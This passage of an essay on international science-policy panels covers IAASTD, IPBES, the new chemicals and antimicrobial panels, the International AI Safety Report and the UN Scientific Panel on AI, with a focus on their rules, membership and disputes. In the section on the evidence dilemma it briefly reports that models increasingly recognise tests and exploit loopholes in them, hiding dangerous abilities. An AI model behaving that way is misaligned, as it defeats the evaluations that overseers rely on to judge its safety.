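Critics from industry and mainstream crop science mostly blamed the choice of experts. Labbouz and Treyer (2010), in *The mobilization of international expertise for global governance in IAASTD*, group their complaints under "imbalance of expertise", a phrase two of the critics used. The organisers had set quotas by sex and region for each chapter's authors and had treated traditional knowledge as equal to science. Rodney Brown, a former senior official at the US Department of Agriculture, objected that "like it or not, not all input is equally valuable."

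There is some evidence that campaign groups organised to influence the assessment. The Pesticide Action Network recruited sympathetic authors and published a guide to what reviewers should criticise, and Greenpeace's member of the bureau circulated a similar appeal. But the other side worked just as hard. Scoones reports that US government employees were heavily involved in the review. One author told him that many comments on the drafts read "delete this sentence", with no reason given. Companies had as many seats on the bureau as campaign groups did, and 68 of the 128 authors of the draft global report came from North America and Europe.

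Keith's more specific complaint, that the assessment undersold GM crops, has held up better than the general charge of bias. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies and found that the crops had raised yields by 22% on average and farmers' profits by 68%, with larger gains in developing countries. A minister who read only the synthesis report would have expected smaller gains, though some of those studies already existed when the assessment was under way.

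The other explanation is that no choice of authors could have produced agreement, because people were arguing about what farming is for. Suppose a GM maize yields 22% more, but farmers who used to save their own seed must now buy it every year from one foreign company. Researchers can measure the yield, the price of the seed and perhaps how many farmers fall into debt after a bad harvest. But the farmers and their government have to decide whether the extra grain is worth the dependence, and another meta-analysis won't settle that for them. Joanna Chataway, Joyce Tait and David Wield, three British specialists in science policy whom Labbouz and Treyer quote, thought compromise impossible where there are "irreconcilable differences of value or ideology", though they too found the report's picture of the new genetics disappointing.

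Scoones accepts this diagnosis and blames the design. Under the rules, neutral experts were supposed to reach a common view, so nobody planned for disagreement. Authors could record dissent in a footnote or a text box, but they had no procedure for examining why two groups read the same evidence differently. He would have had participants negotiate values openly from the start. Some of his interviewees thought him too hard on the assessment, and one reviewer told him that getting technical scientists to take social science seriously was a great achievement in itself.

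Each explanation seems right about part of the report. Yields were a factual matter, and a more balanced team might have described them better. The same team would still have had to write about patents, trade and small farms, where the companies and the campaigners wanted different things.

Labbouz and Treyer suggest a third reading, in which the assessment failed to build consensus but did quite well as an intervention in a long argument about farming. It gave standing to ecological methods and small farms, and international meetings on agricultural research and food security went on to discuss its results. This reading fits how its leaders presented it. According to the summary, the assessment would offer options without recommendations, yet Watson told reporters that "business as usual is not an option", and Hans Herren, one of the two co-chairs, called that the main message. But the reading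 is a poor defence for a body built on the IPCC's model, which depends on governments and companies believing that the assessors have not picked a side.

### What IPBES copied and what it changed

In April 2012, 94 governments meeting in Panama City founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, or IPBES. Ecosystem services are the things people get from nature, such as clean water, timber and the pollination of crops. The platform now has more than 150 member governments and a secretariat in Bonn.

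IPBES copied the IPCC's basic structure, with a governing plenary, volunteer authors and a Summary for Policymakers that governments approve. Pouget and colleagues judge that governments usually review IPBES summaries in less detail than IPCC ones.

The founders of IPBES left its agenda open, so it takes requests from governments, the biodiversity treaties and UN bodies instead of repeating one very large assessment. The plenary chooses among the requests, and campaign groups, scientific societies and others can also send in suggestions. The platform sets up a team of authors for each subject and disbands it afterwards, whereas the IPCC has three permanent working groups. The first subject was pollinators and food production, and the summary appeared in 2016 after about two years' work. A narrow report produced on request can reach a ministry while it is still deciding its policy on pollinators,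 but a subject nobody asks about may wait for years.

IPBES also has three jobs besides assessment, which is the IPCC's only job. It is supposed to encourage new research where knowledge is missing, help governments find tools for making policy, and build the skills of people and institutions in poorer countries.

Stakeholders have a limited role in IPBES. Organisations other than governments may nominate experts, and up to a fifth of an author team can come from their lists. Stakeholders have no seats on the bureau, unlike in the agricultural assessment. A 25-member Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, with five scientists from each UN region, oversees the choice of authors and the quality of the work.

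In 2014 Axel Hochkirch, Philip McGowan and Jeroen van der Sluijs objected in a letter to *Nature* (*Biodiversity reports need author rules*) that two lead authors of the IPBES pollinator assessment worked for agrochemical companies. Such companies make the insecticides that many people suspected of harming bees. Company scientists were useful as authors because they know the products and the unpublished tests, but IPBES had chosen them before it had any formal rule for judging their interests. Its plenary adopted a conflict of interest policy in January 2015.

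Both the IPCC and IPBES let authors use grey literature if they check its quality. IPBES's boldest change is to also use indigenous and local knowledge, meaning what communities know from living in a place for generations, much of which nobody has written down. For its pollinator report, IPBES held a workshop in Panama where holders of such knowledge discussed pollinators with the authors. It later adopted a standard approach, with dialogues at several stages of an assessment.

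The 2019 *Global Assessment*, written by 145 authors from 50 countries, shows what indigenous and local knowledge can add. Its best-known finding, that around a million species face extinction, came from conventional science. It also drew on indicators that indigenous peoples and local communities use themselves, such as the condition of grazing land or the numbers of animals they hunt. Of these, 72% showed nature getting worse. This figure is valuable because it covers places where no scientist has kept long records, but a reader can't check a herder's judgement the way they can check a satellite series. It is also hard to combine what fishers know about individual bays into a finding about oceans.

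### "Nature's contributions to people"

IPBES also had a dispute about framing, among scientists who all wanted to protect nature. In January 2018 the Argentine ecologist Sandra Díaz and many colleagues in the platform published *Assessing nature's contributions to people* in *Science*. They proposed that IPBES assess "nature's contributions to people" and treat ecosystem services as part of that idea.

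Díaz and her colleagues objected that ecologists and economists had built the older concept, and that it presents nature as a stock of goods from which services flow. It lists culture as one kind of service, but they argued that culture affects how people see everything on the list. An economist would count a salmon run as tonnes of food and value its recreation and scenery separately. Those categories may make no sense to a people whose ceremonies and family obligations are tied to the salmon. The new scheme therefore allows two kinds of description, one with 18 general categories that authors can compare across the world, and one in the terms that a particular community uses. It also counts harms, such as diseases and crop pests.

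Many ecosystem services researchers objected to this. Leon Braat, the editor of the journal *Ecosystem Services*, replied in an editorial with five reasons why his journal would not have accepted the article. He and others pointed out that work on ecosystem services had included culture and social science for years, and feared that a new term would confuse officials who had only just learned the old one. Ehsan Masood's *The battle for the soul of biodiversity* (2018), in *Nature*, reported that the dispute threatened to weaken the global assessment then under way. *Welcoming different perspectives in IPBES*, by Garry Peterson and colleagues (2018), was calmer and argued that the platform had room for both ideas.

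The critics were right that Díaz and her colleagues had made the older research sound narrower than it was. But the change served a practical purpose by giving governments and indigenous organisations that distrusted putting prices on nature a reason to stay in a platform that didn't require it. The agricultural assessment had lost participants over a framing they could not accept. The change did less damage than Masood's article suggested it might. The 2019 report used the new term and found that 14 of the 18 categories had declined since 1970, and the plenary approved it. In 2022 governments approved an IPBES assessment of the different ways people value nature, which is roughly what Scoones had wanted the agricultural assessors to discuss openly.

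### The external review of 2019

As its first work programme ended, IPBES commissioned an independent review, coordinated by the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. Members of the review panel set out its conclusions in *The 2019 review of IPBES and future priorities* (2020), by Anne-Sophie Stevance, Peter Bridgewater and colleagues. They credited the platform with establishing itself quickly and producing assessments that people took seriously, but found that its other three functions had lagged behind. They wanted a clearer strategy, more deliberate work with stakeholders, and much more attention to what happened to reports after governments approved them.

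This finding is awkward for IPBES, whose founders deliberately gave it more to do than the IPCC. Assessments attract money and attention because they have authors, deadlines and a launch, and the work of helping a ministry use an assessment does not have these features. Funding is now a more pressing problem, because the January 2026 order that withdrew the United States from the IPCC also covers IPBES.

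### What the newest panels took from the IPCC

Governments have since designed a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, and UN agencies have been setting up one on antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Hughes wrote her study of the IPCC for the designers of the antimicrobial resistance panel. The study draws on long research into the IPCC, including more than 40 interviews.

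Hughes's main lesson is that the people who will have to act on an assessment should help make it. Officials who comment on a draft learn the science, and their ministries have to agree on a position before the approval meeting. Taking part therefore spreads the findings before the assessment is approved, and she thinks it also creates a sense of ownership.

Too few governments get this benefit. About 120 of the IPCC's 195 members attend a typical plenary, and around 40 are active in making decisions and approving reports. Richer countries often have national climate assessments to fall back on. Many poorer ones rely on the IPCC's reports to set their priorities, yet have the least say in them. Paying for travel has not solved this, because approval sessions often overrun and delegates on funded tickets have had to fly home before the end. The choice of authors is also uneven. For the fourth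 assessment, only half of the developing countries' focal points nominated anyone, compared with more than 90% of those in developed countries.

Hughes attributes part of the trouble to the IPCC's founders, who gave it no mandate or budget for building skills. Its staff have had to improvise with training sessions, shared libraries and junior "chapter scientists", who learn the work while helping the authors. She also advises designers of such bodies to consider which ministry will receive the reports. Most IPCC focal points are in environment departments or weather offices, which may lack the authority to get an answer from a finance ministry.

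The chemicals panel keeps the IPCC's intergovernmental form but has some different functions. The UN Environment Assembly decided in March 2022 that such a panel should exist, and after three years of negotiation governments agreed to establish it on 20 June 2025 in Punta del Este, Uruguay. Governments sit in its plenary, and it assesses existing research without prescribing policy. Like IPBES, it has a separate committee of experts from several disciplines. Its formal functions include building capacity and "horizon scanning", the search for problems that few people have yet noticed.

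Its hardest question was what role to give companies. Chemical makers hold much of the data on their own products, and some participants argued that they should therefore take a direct part in the work. Andreas Schäffer and colleagues (2023) rejected this in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution*. They listed the tactics that industries have used to manufacture doubt about evidence, and proposed that an independent auditor check both the participants and the content of the assessments. The IPCC has no such auditor. Company engineers did honest work on the ozone treaty's technology panel, but the law already required their firms to give up the chemicals. Most chemicals have no legal deadline, so their makers have more to gain from delay. Governments called the chemicals panel's first plenary for February 2026 in Geneva, and the panel has yet to publish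 an assessment.

For antimicrobial resistance, it was an open question whether to have an intergovernmental panel. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly's political declaration on the subject asked the FAO, the UN Environment Programme, the World Health Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health to set up an independent panel on the evidence. The four agencies consulted on its founding documents during 2025. Under this plan the agencies convene the experts, and governments do not control the panel as they control the IPCC.

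Hughes argues that the choice between the two arrangements should depend on who will use the findings, and she does not say which is better. Here the users include governments as well as the doctors, vets, farmers and drug companies who decide from day to day how antibiotics are used. An independent panel could also report faster, because it would not spend a week negotiating every summary. But officials would then miss the process that leads them to regard the text as their own.

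It would also have no obvious place to send its conclusions. Hughes wants both the panel and the negotiations to be accountable to the science, and she cites the formal role of IPCC reports in the Paris Agreement's global stocktake. The chemicals panel can report to several existing treaties, including those on mercury and long-lasting pollutants. There is no treaty on antimicrobial resistance, so a government that ignores the findings of the new panel on it will not have to explain itself to other governments in treaty negotiations.

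## The International AI Safety Report

France and Canada first proposed an IPCC for AI in 2018, and that December they announced an International Panel on AI, to be modeled on the IPCC. By the time it opened in June 2020, more governments had joined and it had become the Global Partnership on AI, which ran its own research projects instead of producing regular assessments. It grew to 28 countries and the European Union, according to Pouget and colleagues. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, absorbed it.

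The release of ChatGPT revived the idea of an assessment body. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, where experts from many countries would try to agree on the opportunities and risks of the most capable systems. Its eleven authors included employees of the leading AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who had shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing.

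Ho and colleagues had doubts about their own proposal. Unlike the IPCC, the commission would have little research to assess, so it might have to hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more. Governments would probably nominate the experts, who would have no established discipline like climate science to protect them from political pressure. They concluded that the rapid change in AI might call for "less institutionalized" panels with less political authority, and four months later Bengio was leading one.

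Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), an October article in the *Financial Times*. The panel would report on which models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years. Companies would report to it, and computer scientists would run it without diplomats or political appointees. Suleyman and Schmidt said the IPCC worked the same way, but governments control its plenary and approve its summaries. They also argued that the panel would avoid conflicts of interest if it did no research and proposed no policies. That is too optimistic, because the panel would depend on information from the companies it was assessing.

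In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. With the support of 28 countries and the EU, it commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, saw the summit as the beginning of a mistake. In *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, it accused the IPCC of pessimism and groupthink, and of letting governments fill its author teams with scientists who shared the governments' ideology. It feared that an AI panel would have the same faults and might one day decide which models companies could sell.

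The IPCC's record only partly supports this. It underestimated sea level rise, and its scientific bureaus choose the authors from people nominated by governments and observer organisations. But the worry about entrenching one view is reasonable for AI, because AI experts disagree about more than climate scientists do. If a panel has to announce a consensus where none exists, it will leave somebody's opinion out. The rules that Britain published for Bengio's report three months after the summit address part of the objection. They require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, and they forbid policy recommendations.

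### Who controls the text

The UK government cited the IPCC as an inspiration for the report's guiding principles, but gave governments much less control over the text than the IPCC does. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. The chair also appoints a group of senior advisers.

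Governments are represented on an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that the UK invited to Bletchley nominates one member, as do the EU and the UN, and the OECD joined later. The panel meets at least twice while a report is being prepared and comments on the drafts. The chair seeks consensus among the members and decides if they can't agree. A member who still objects can ask for a note of dissent in a footnote or an appendix. Governments can therefore object publicly to a sentence but can't remove it.

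Nominees don't have to be scientists. The first American member came from the Department of Commerce, the Japanese member was a Sony executive, and Italy sent a lawyer. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* still showed vacancies for Australia and the Philippines.

About 30 people write the report, most of them from universities, research institutes and charities. The advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has also warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor has been one of the writers since the first full report. This mix of views protects against groupthink better than the written rules do. The rules call for "a breadth of views" but let the chair decide what that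 means, so a future chair could appoint a team with a narrower range of views without breaking them.

The secretariat handles administration, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Most of its staff work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The rest work at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

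The field moves too fast to wait for peer review, so the report's procedures let writers cite sources that have not been peer reviewed if they are "high-quality." Much of this material comes from the companies that make the models. The writers therefore put an asterisk beside any reference published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half of its authors working for one.

Companies have taken on a larger role over time. Bengio kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next one. Fourteen firms, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the first full report, and eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, this time including OpenAI. Specialists comment on early drafts before a combined draft goes to the panel, the senior advisers, the companies and the civil society groups. The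 writers take up comments "where appropriate" but, unlike IPCC authors, don't have to answer each one in writing.

### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

| Edition | Published | Experts | Nominated the advisory panel | Presented for the summit in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Seoul |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Paris |
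| Second full report | February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | New Delhi |

The count of experts includes the advisory panel and the senior advisers as well as the writers.

Bengio's team produced the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), in about six months. In a closing note, he admitted that because of the rush, the report omitted or barely covered some important subjects, and said the next edition should be clearer about how reliable each piece of research was. The team could not say how fast AI would improve. Some of its experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

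The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), covered what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how people might reduce them. It sorted the risks into three groups: malicious use, such as fraud with a cloned voice; malfunctions, such as false medical advice; and systemic risks from widespread use, such as lost jobs or hospitals and banks depending on the same few models.

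Writing on this edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Before publication, Bengio added a note to the front acknowledging that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He advised people to read the risk assessments with this in mind. The episode counts against the charge of alarmism, since on this point the report had underestimated what AI could do.

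The team responded by publishing shorter reports between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025. Bengio wrote in its foreword that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The report covered models that work through a problem in steps before answering, and found that the longest software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown within a year from 18 minutes of human work to more than two hours. Models have since far exceeded that figure. The second update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in November and covered safeguards. It found that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

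The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrows the subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, and leaves such questions to other bodies, including the new UN panel on AI. It still covers jobs and adds a chapter on human autonomy, which looks at whether people who rely on AI lose the habit of thinking critically.

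For the 2026 edition, the team also worked with the OECD to set out four scenarios for AI in 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, and took forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. These help governments plan under uncertainty. But they are expert judgements about the future, so the team can't check them against the literature as it can check a claim about last year's models.

### The evidence dilemma

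The report's most influential idea is the "evidence dilemma". As Bengio described it in 2025, a government that acts on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do might leave society unprepared or make it impossible to prevent harm. The 2026 edition adds that early measures can become entrenched even if they don't work.

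This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge worried that society would come to depend on a technology, while Bengio and his colleagues worry more that harm could come quickly, before anyone has good data on it. A city that depends on cars can rebuild its streets over thirty years, but it could not undo an epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help.

Biological weapons illustrate the dilemma. Before releasing new models in 2025, several companies tested whether the models could help a novice make such a weapon. A test can show that a model answers questions about laboratory work as well as an expert does, but not that a novice would succeed in the laboratory, where materials and manual skill also matter. Nobody would run the full experiment of having novices try to make a weapon. The companies could not rule out the danger, so they released the models with extra safeguards,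 accepting that these might prove unnecessary.

The 2025 report describes two approaches that may ease the dilemma. A company or regulator can decide in advance that a certain test result will trigger certain protections, so nobody has to argue about the response when the result comes in. Or it can require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, so the developer bears the consequences if evidence is missing.

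Both arrangements depend on tests that work. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that such testing had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected and trigger no warning. Most of these schemes are also voluntary, so the company that stands to lose money from a delay often chooses the threshold and runs the test.

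The dilemma can seem worse than it is when presented as a choice between acting and waiting. Some measures do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and they also produce evidence. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is one such measure, unlike banning a whole class of models. Collingridge preferred reversible decisions, which would favour the reporting rule. The report's writers may not recommend either measure, but they can say how easily each could be undone.

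The idea has since spread beyond the report. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, warned in July 2026 that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose the chance to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Ireland's dissent and the American absence

The interim report ends with a page headed "Differing views". Both entries come from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the panel, then at Science Foundation Ireland, the national research funder. He thought the report's tone "excessively negative". Although the report stated that the future of AI was not settled, he feared that its language would make policymakers feel the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and so give the report less attention.

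In his other entry, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments done before anyone builds a system, and called it a significant omission that the report left these out.

Seoighe's complaint about tone is partly about scope, since a report that covers only risks will sound gloomy, as a list of a drug's side effects does. But he also had a point about the wording. The conclusion used the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it, to argue that there was an "urgent need" to spend resources on the risks. That is very close to a policy recommendation, which the procedures forbid.

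The next edition was a little warmer in tone. Its opening pages state that most of the time, in most applications, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective, and its key findings end by stating that people's choices will determine the future of AI. Bengio did not attribute these changes to Ireland, so its influence is plausible but unconfirmed. Seoighe's requests on substance had less effect. The 2025 chapter on managing risk still focused on technical approaches. The 2026 edition covers institutions and society's ability to recover from harm more fully, but its narrower scope takes it further from the human rights questions he raised.

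Only one of the 32 panel members used the right to dissent in 2024, and the contents pages of the two full editions list no section on differing views. This could mean that the members were satisfied, or that officials with no power over the text saw little to gain from objecting publicly. Most of the disagreement appears in the body of the report. For example, the 2025 edition records that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI within several years, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood but think the risk deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. The report does not identify these experts or give the number who hold each view.

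Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to support the final version. The United States had a nominee on the panel in 2024 and 2025, and the July 2025 list named a Commerce Department lawyer, but the published edition does not list the country. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in a summary on Bengio's website, count 29 nations on the panel, one fewer than before. The Commerce Department did not explain the decision, so it is unclear whether the government disliked the content or was simply withdrawing from international bodies, as it did from the IPCC in January 2026.

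Governments don't approve the report, so the American decision not to endorse it did not change the text, and researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other American universities still helped to write it. The agricultural assessment of 2008 suffered more when the United States withheld full approval, because government approval was supposed to give its summary authority. The American decision on the AI report still matters because most of the leading AI companies are American, and their government can now ignore findings it never endorsed.

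### What the report leaves out

Pouget and colleagues, writing after the interim report, praised it as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks. They also listed its limits, most of which still apply. One is that the report excludes the benefits of AI, which the 2025 edition calls "vast" but beyond its scope. A health minister in a country with few doctors needs to know both how often a medical chatbot gives bad advice and how many patients would otherwise get no advice, but the report can help only with the first question. Pouget and colleagues expected a narrow focus on risk to frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on AI. The Indian minister's foreword to the 2026 edition hints at this concern by calling for fair access to computing power and data as well as safety.

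The report covers only general-purpose AI. It leaves out the algorithms that choose what people see on social media and the facial recognition software that police forces use, although both already affect many people. This narrow scope makes a yearly report possible, but a reader who took the report for a survey of all AI would miss much of the harm AI already does.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first full report for dealing mainly with technical ways of reducing risk, and for treating reliability as if it were the same as safety. For instance, a hospital's software could reliably recommend the standard dose of a drug, but if nurses trusted it so much that they stopped asking about allergies, the ward would become less safe, and improving the software's arithmetic would not help. The criticism fits the 2025 edition, whose chapter on managing risk was entirely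 about technical approaches. It fits the 2026 edition less well, because that one discusses how organisations manage risk and how people come to trust AI too readily.

Pouget and colleagues also note that the writers cannot use confidential data. Companies hold unpublished test results and know how people use their products and what has gone wrong. Governments hold secret research on weapons, and the 2025 edition acknowledges that this makes it difficult to fully assess biological and chemical risks. The writers therefore depend on what companies choose to publish. The 2026 edition lists 12 example language systems, and the sources for 11 of them carry the asterisk that marks industry sources. Companies can correct mistakes when they review a draft, but the review gives the writers no right to see confidential data.

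Finally, the British government holds the report's copyright. Pouget and colleagues say that it also set the procedures unilaterally, while the UK government (2025) says that the chair and the panel agreed them. Both accounts could be true if the panel accepted rules that British officials had drafted, but either way most of the world's countries had no part in setting them. The UK has promised to provide the secretariat until governments agree on a permanent international home for the report. Pouget and colleagues proposed such a home in 2024, with the report running alongside a broader UN assessment, but British officials were still running the secretariat when the 2026 edition came out.

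## The UN Scientific Panel on AI: mandate and membership

Every UN member could help design the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whereas most governments had no part in setting the rules for the International AI Safety Report. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to create the Panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners would discuss the Panel's findings. According to the UN's *FAQ*, both ideas came from a temporary advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023.

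The Compact left open who would choose the scientists and how much governments would control them. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led eight months of talks on these questions in New York in 2025.

### What governments wanted

The Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries, wanted the Panel to resemble the IPCC. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (February 2025), the bloc asked for a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists. It also wanted the Panel, unlike the IPCC, to be able to commission studies where research was missing, particularly on developing countries.

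Tony Oweke recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". He negotiated for the G77 before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, so this is one side's account. But it fits the EU's statement at the end of the talks that it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first.

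Oweke says his side wanted only a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, along with more say over nominations. The G77's opening position went much further, seeking an IPCC-style plenary that would decide what the reports cover and approve their summaries. Oweke may be describing a later position, after the group had made concessions. Either side could have cited the IPCC in its favour. Its plenary gives every government a seat, which matters most to countries with few experts of their own, but in early 2025 it was already failing to agree on its own timetable.

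### Six months of drafts

The first outline, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed open nominations under a selection committee. In March the G77 "strongly" rejected the committee because the group wanted governments to elect the leadership themselves. Later drafts proposed several ways of giving governments a role.

| Text | Who would choose the members | Governments' regular channel to the Panel |
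|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; General Assembly elects 40 advisers | The annual Dialogue only |
| First revision, 15 May | An appointment committee of 20 | A Plenary on AI, twice a year |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes 40 names; Assembly appoints | One Assembly session a year |
| Third revision, 24 June | As in June's earlier draft, with at most two members per nationality | Up to two Assembly sessions a year |
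| Fourth revision, 17 July | Secretary-General and Assembly, with at most two members per affiliation | Up to two Assembly sessions a year |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Secretary-General and Assembly, with at most two members per nationality or affiliation | Up to two Assembly sessions a year |

The zero draft divided the Panel into 40 advisers and 20 experts. Governments would have elected the advisers, with equal numbers from each of the UN's five regional groups, but the Secretary-General's experts would have overseen everything the Panel produced. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, liked the small expert committee and wanted company scientists on it. It also asked for a clear statement that the Panel would do no research of its own. The final text limits the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so the G77 lost the power to commission studies.

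The first revision came closest to a compromise. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a Plenary on AI under the General Assembly that would have discussed the Panel's work and advised it. The Plenary would also have elected half of the 20-member appointment committee, with the Secretary-General picking the other half, but it would have had no power to approve reports. Researchers were proposing stronger versions at the time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a council of 40 states that could amend and approve reports by a two-thirds vote. A handful of countries could not have blocked a report under that rule, whereas they can under the IPCC's consensus rule.

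The second revision, which dropped both the Plenary and the appointment committee, drew objections from governments that wanted more control and campaigners who wanted governments to have less. Global Partners Digital, a charity that works on human rights and digital policy, called the new selection process state-centric in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) and asked for a broader role for outsiders. It also reported that the G77 could not support the draft and insisted on the primacy of member states.

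Each had a point, but the Secretary-General gained the most, because the Assembly would appoint the members from a list of exactly 40 names that he had drawn up.

The UN draft of 4 June only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, though it covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. The UN (2025) draft of 24 June made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives, and later texts did not restore them. The final wording covers interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", which leaves it unclear whether a merely apparent conflict counts. The ozone treaty's technology panel expressly includes apparent conflicts in its definition.

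The UN text of 17 July also removed a reference to nominations from member states. The final resolution restored it, requiring the Secretary-General to give such nominations "due consideration". This met only a small part of the G77's opening demands. The G77 joined the consensus in August, but said its flexibility did not mean it was willing to compromise on its priorities, which included a say in nominations and a "strong intergovernmental framework".

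Governments also weakened what the Dialogue would produce. Under the June draft it would have led to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and under the July draft to a declaration. The final text provides only for consultations on "common understandings". This probably makes it easier for the Panel to stay independent, because AI has no treaty talks like those that make IPCC delegates fight over sentences. If governments start such talks, they may want more control over the Panel's wording.

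### The terms of resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, representing neither their governments nor their employers. UN staff may not join. The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one.

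Every year the Panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and present it at the Dialogue. The International AI Safety Report does not cover opportunities. The Panel may also publish thematic briefs, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

The ban on prescription has already come under pressure. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June 2026, the G77 asked whether to expect "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China said it hoped for practical ones. India warned the Panel against policy prescription. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript).

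The resolution covers only the non-military uses of AI. Global Partners Digital feared that this would exclude systems with both civilian and military uses. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel had avoided military applications but had covered cyberattacks and misuse by criminals or terrorists. A criminal gang's use of a model to find a flaw in a power company's software is therefore within the Panel's remit, but an army's use of the same model for the same purpose is not.

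The Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own, and the Panel's members are unpaid. The UN provides a secretariat from existing resources. States, foundations and private companies may make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The text does not prohibit an AI company from helping to pay for an assessment of its own products. At a press conference in February 2026, a reporter told Guterres that the UN had no resources to spare for the Panel, and he answered that he had "no doubt" about finding the money.

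The Panel's future is uncertain. The Assembly may use a review of the Global Digital Compact, planned for 2027, to decide whether to continue the Panel. The G77 had opposed any such review. The July 2026 report is preliminary, and Bengio expects the first full annual report in 2027, so governments may have only one full report to judge by. The zero draft would have staggered members' terms to preserve continuity, but under the resolution all 40 terms end together in February 2029, with no provision on reappointment.

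### The appointments and the vote

Candidates had about five weeks, until 31 October 2025, to apply. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* asked for expertise in AI, its applications, or related fields such as ethics and law, and accepted submissions only in English. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied.

The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. Oweke says governments wanted to confine the UN to administrative support, and reviewing candidates fits poorly with that limit. The UN has explained its criteria in general terms, but its FAQ does not describe how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40.

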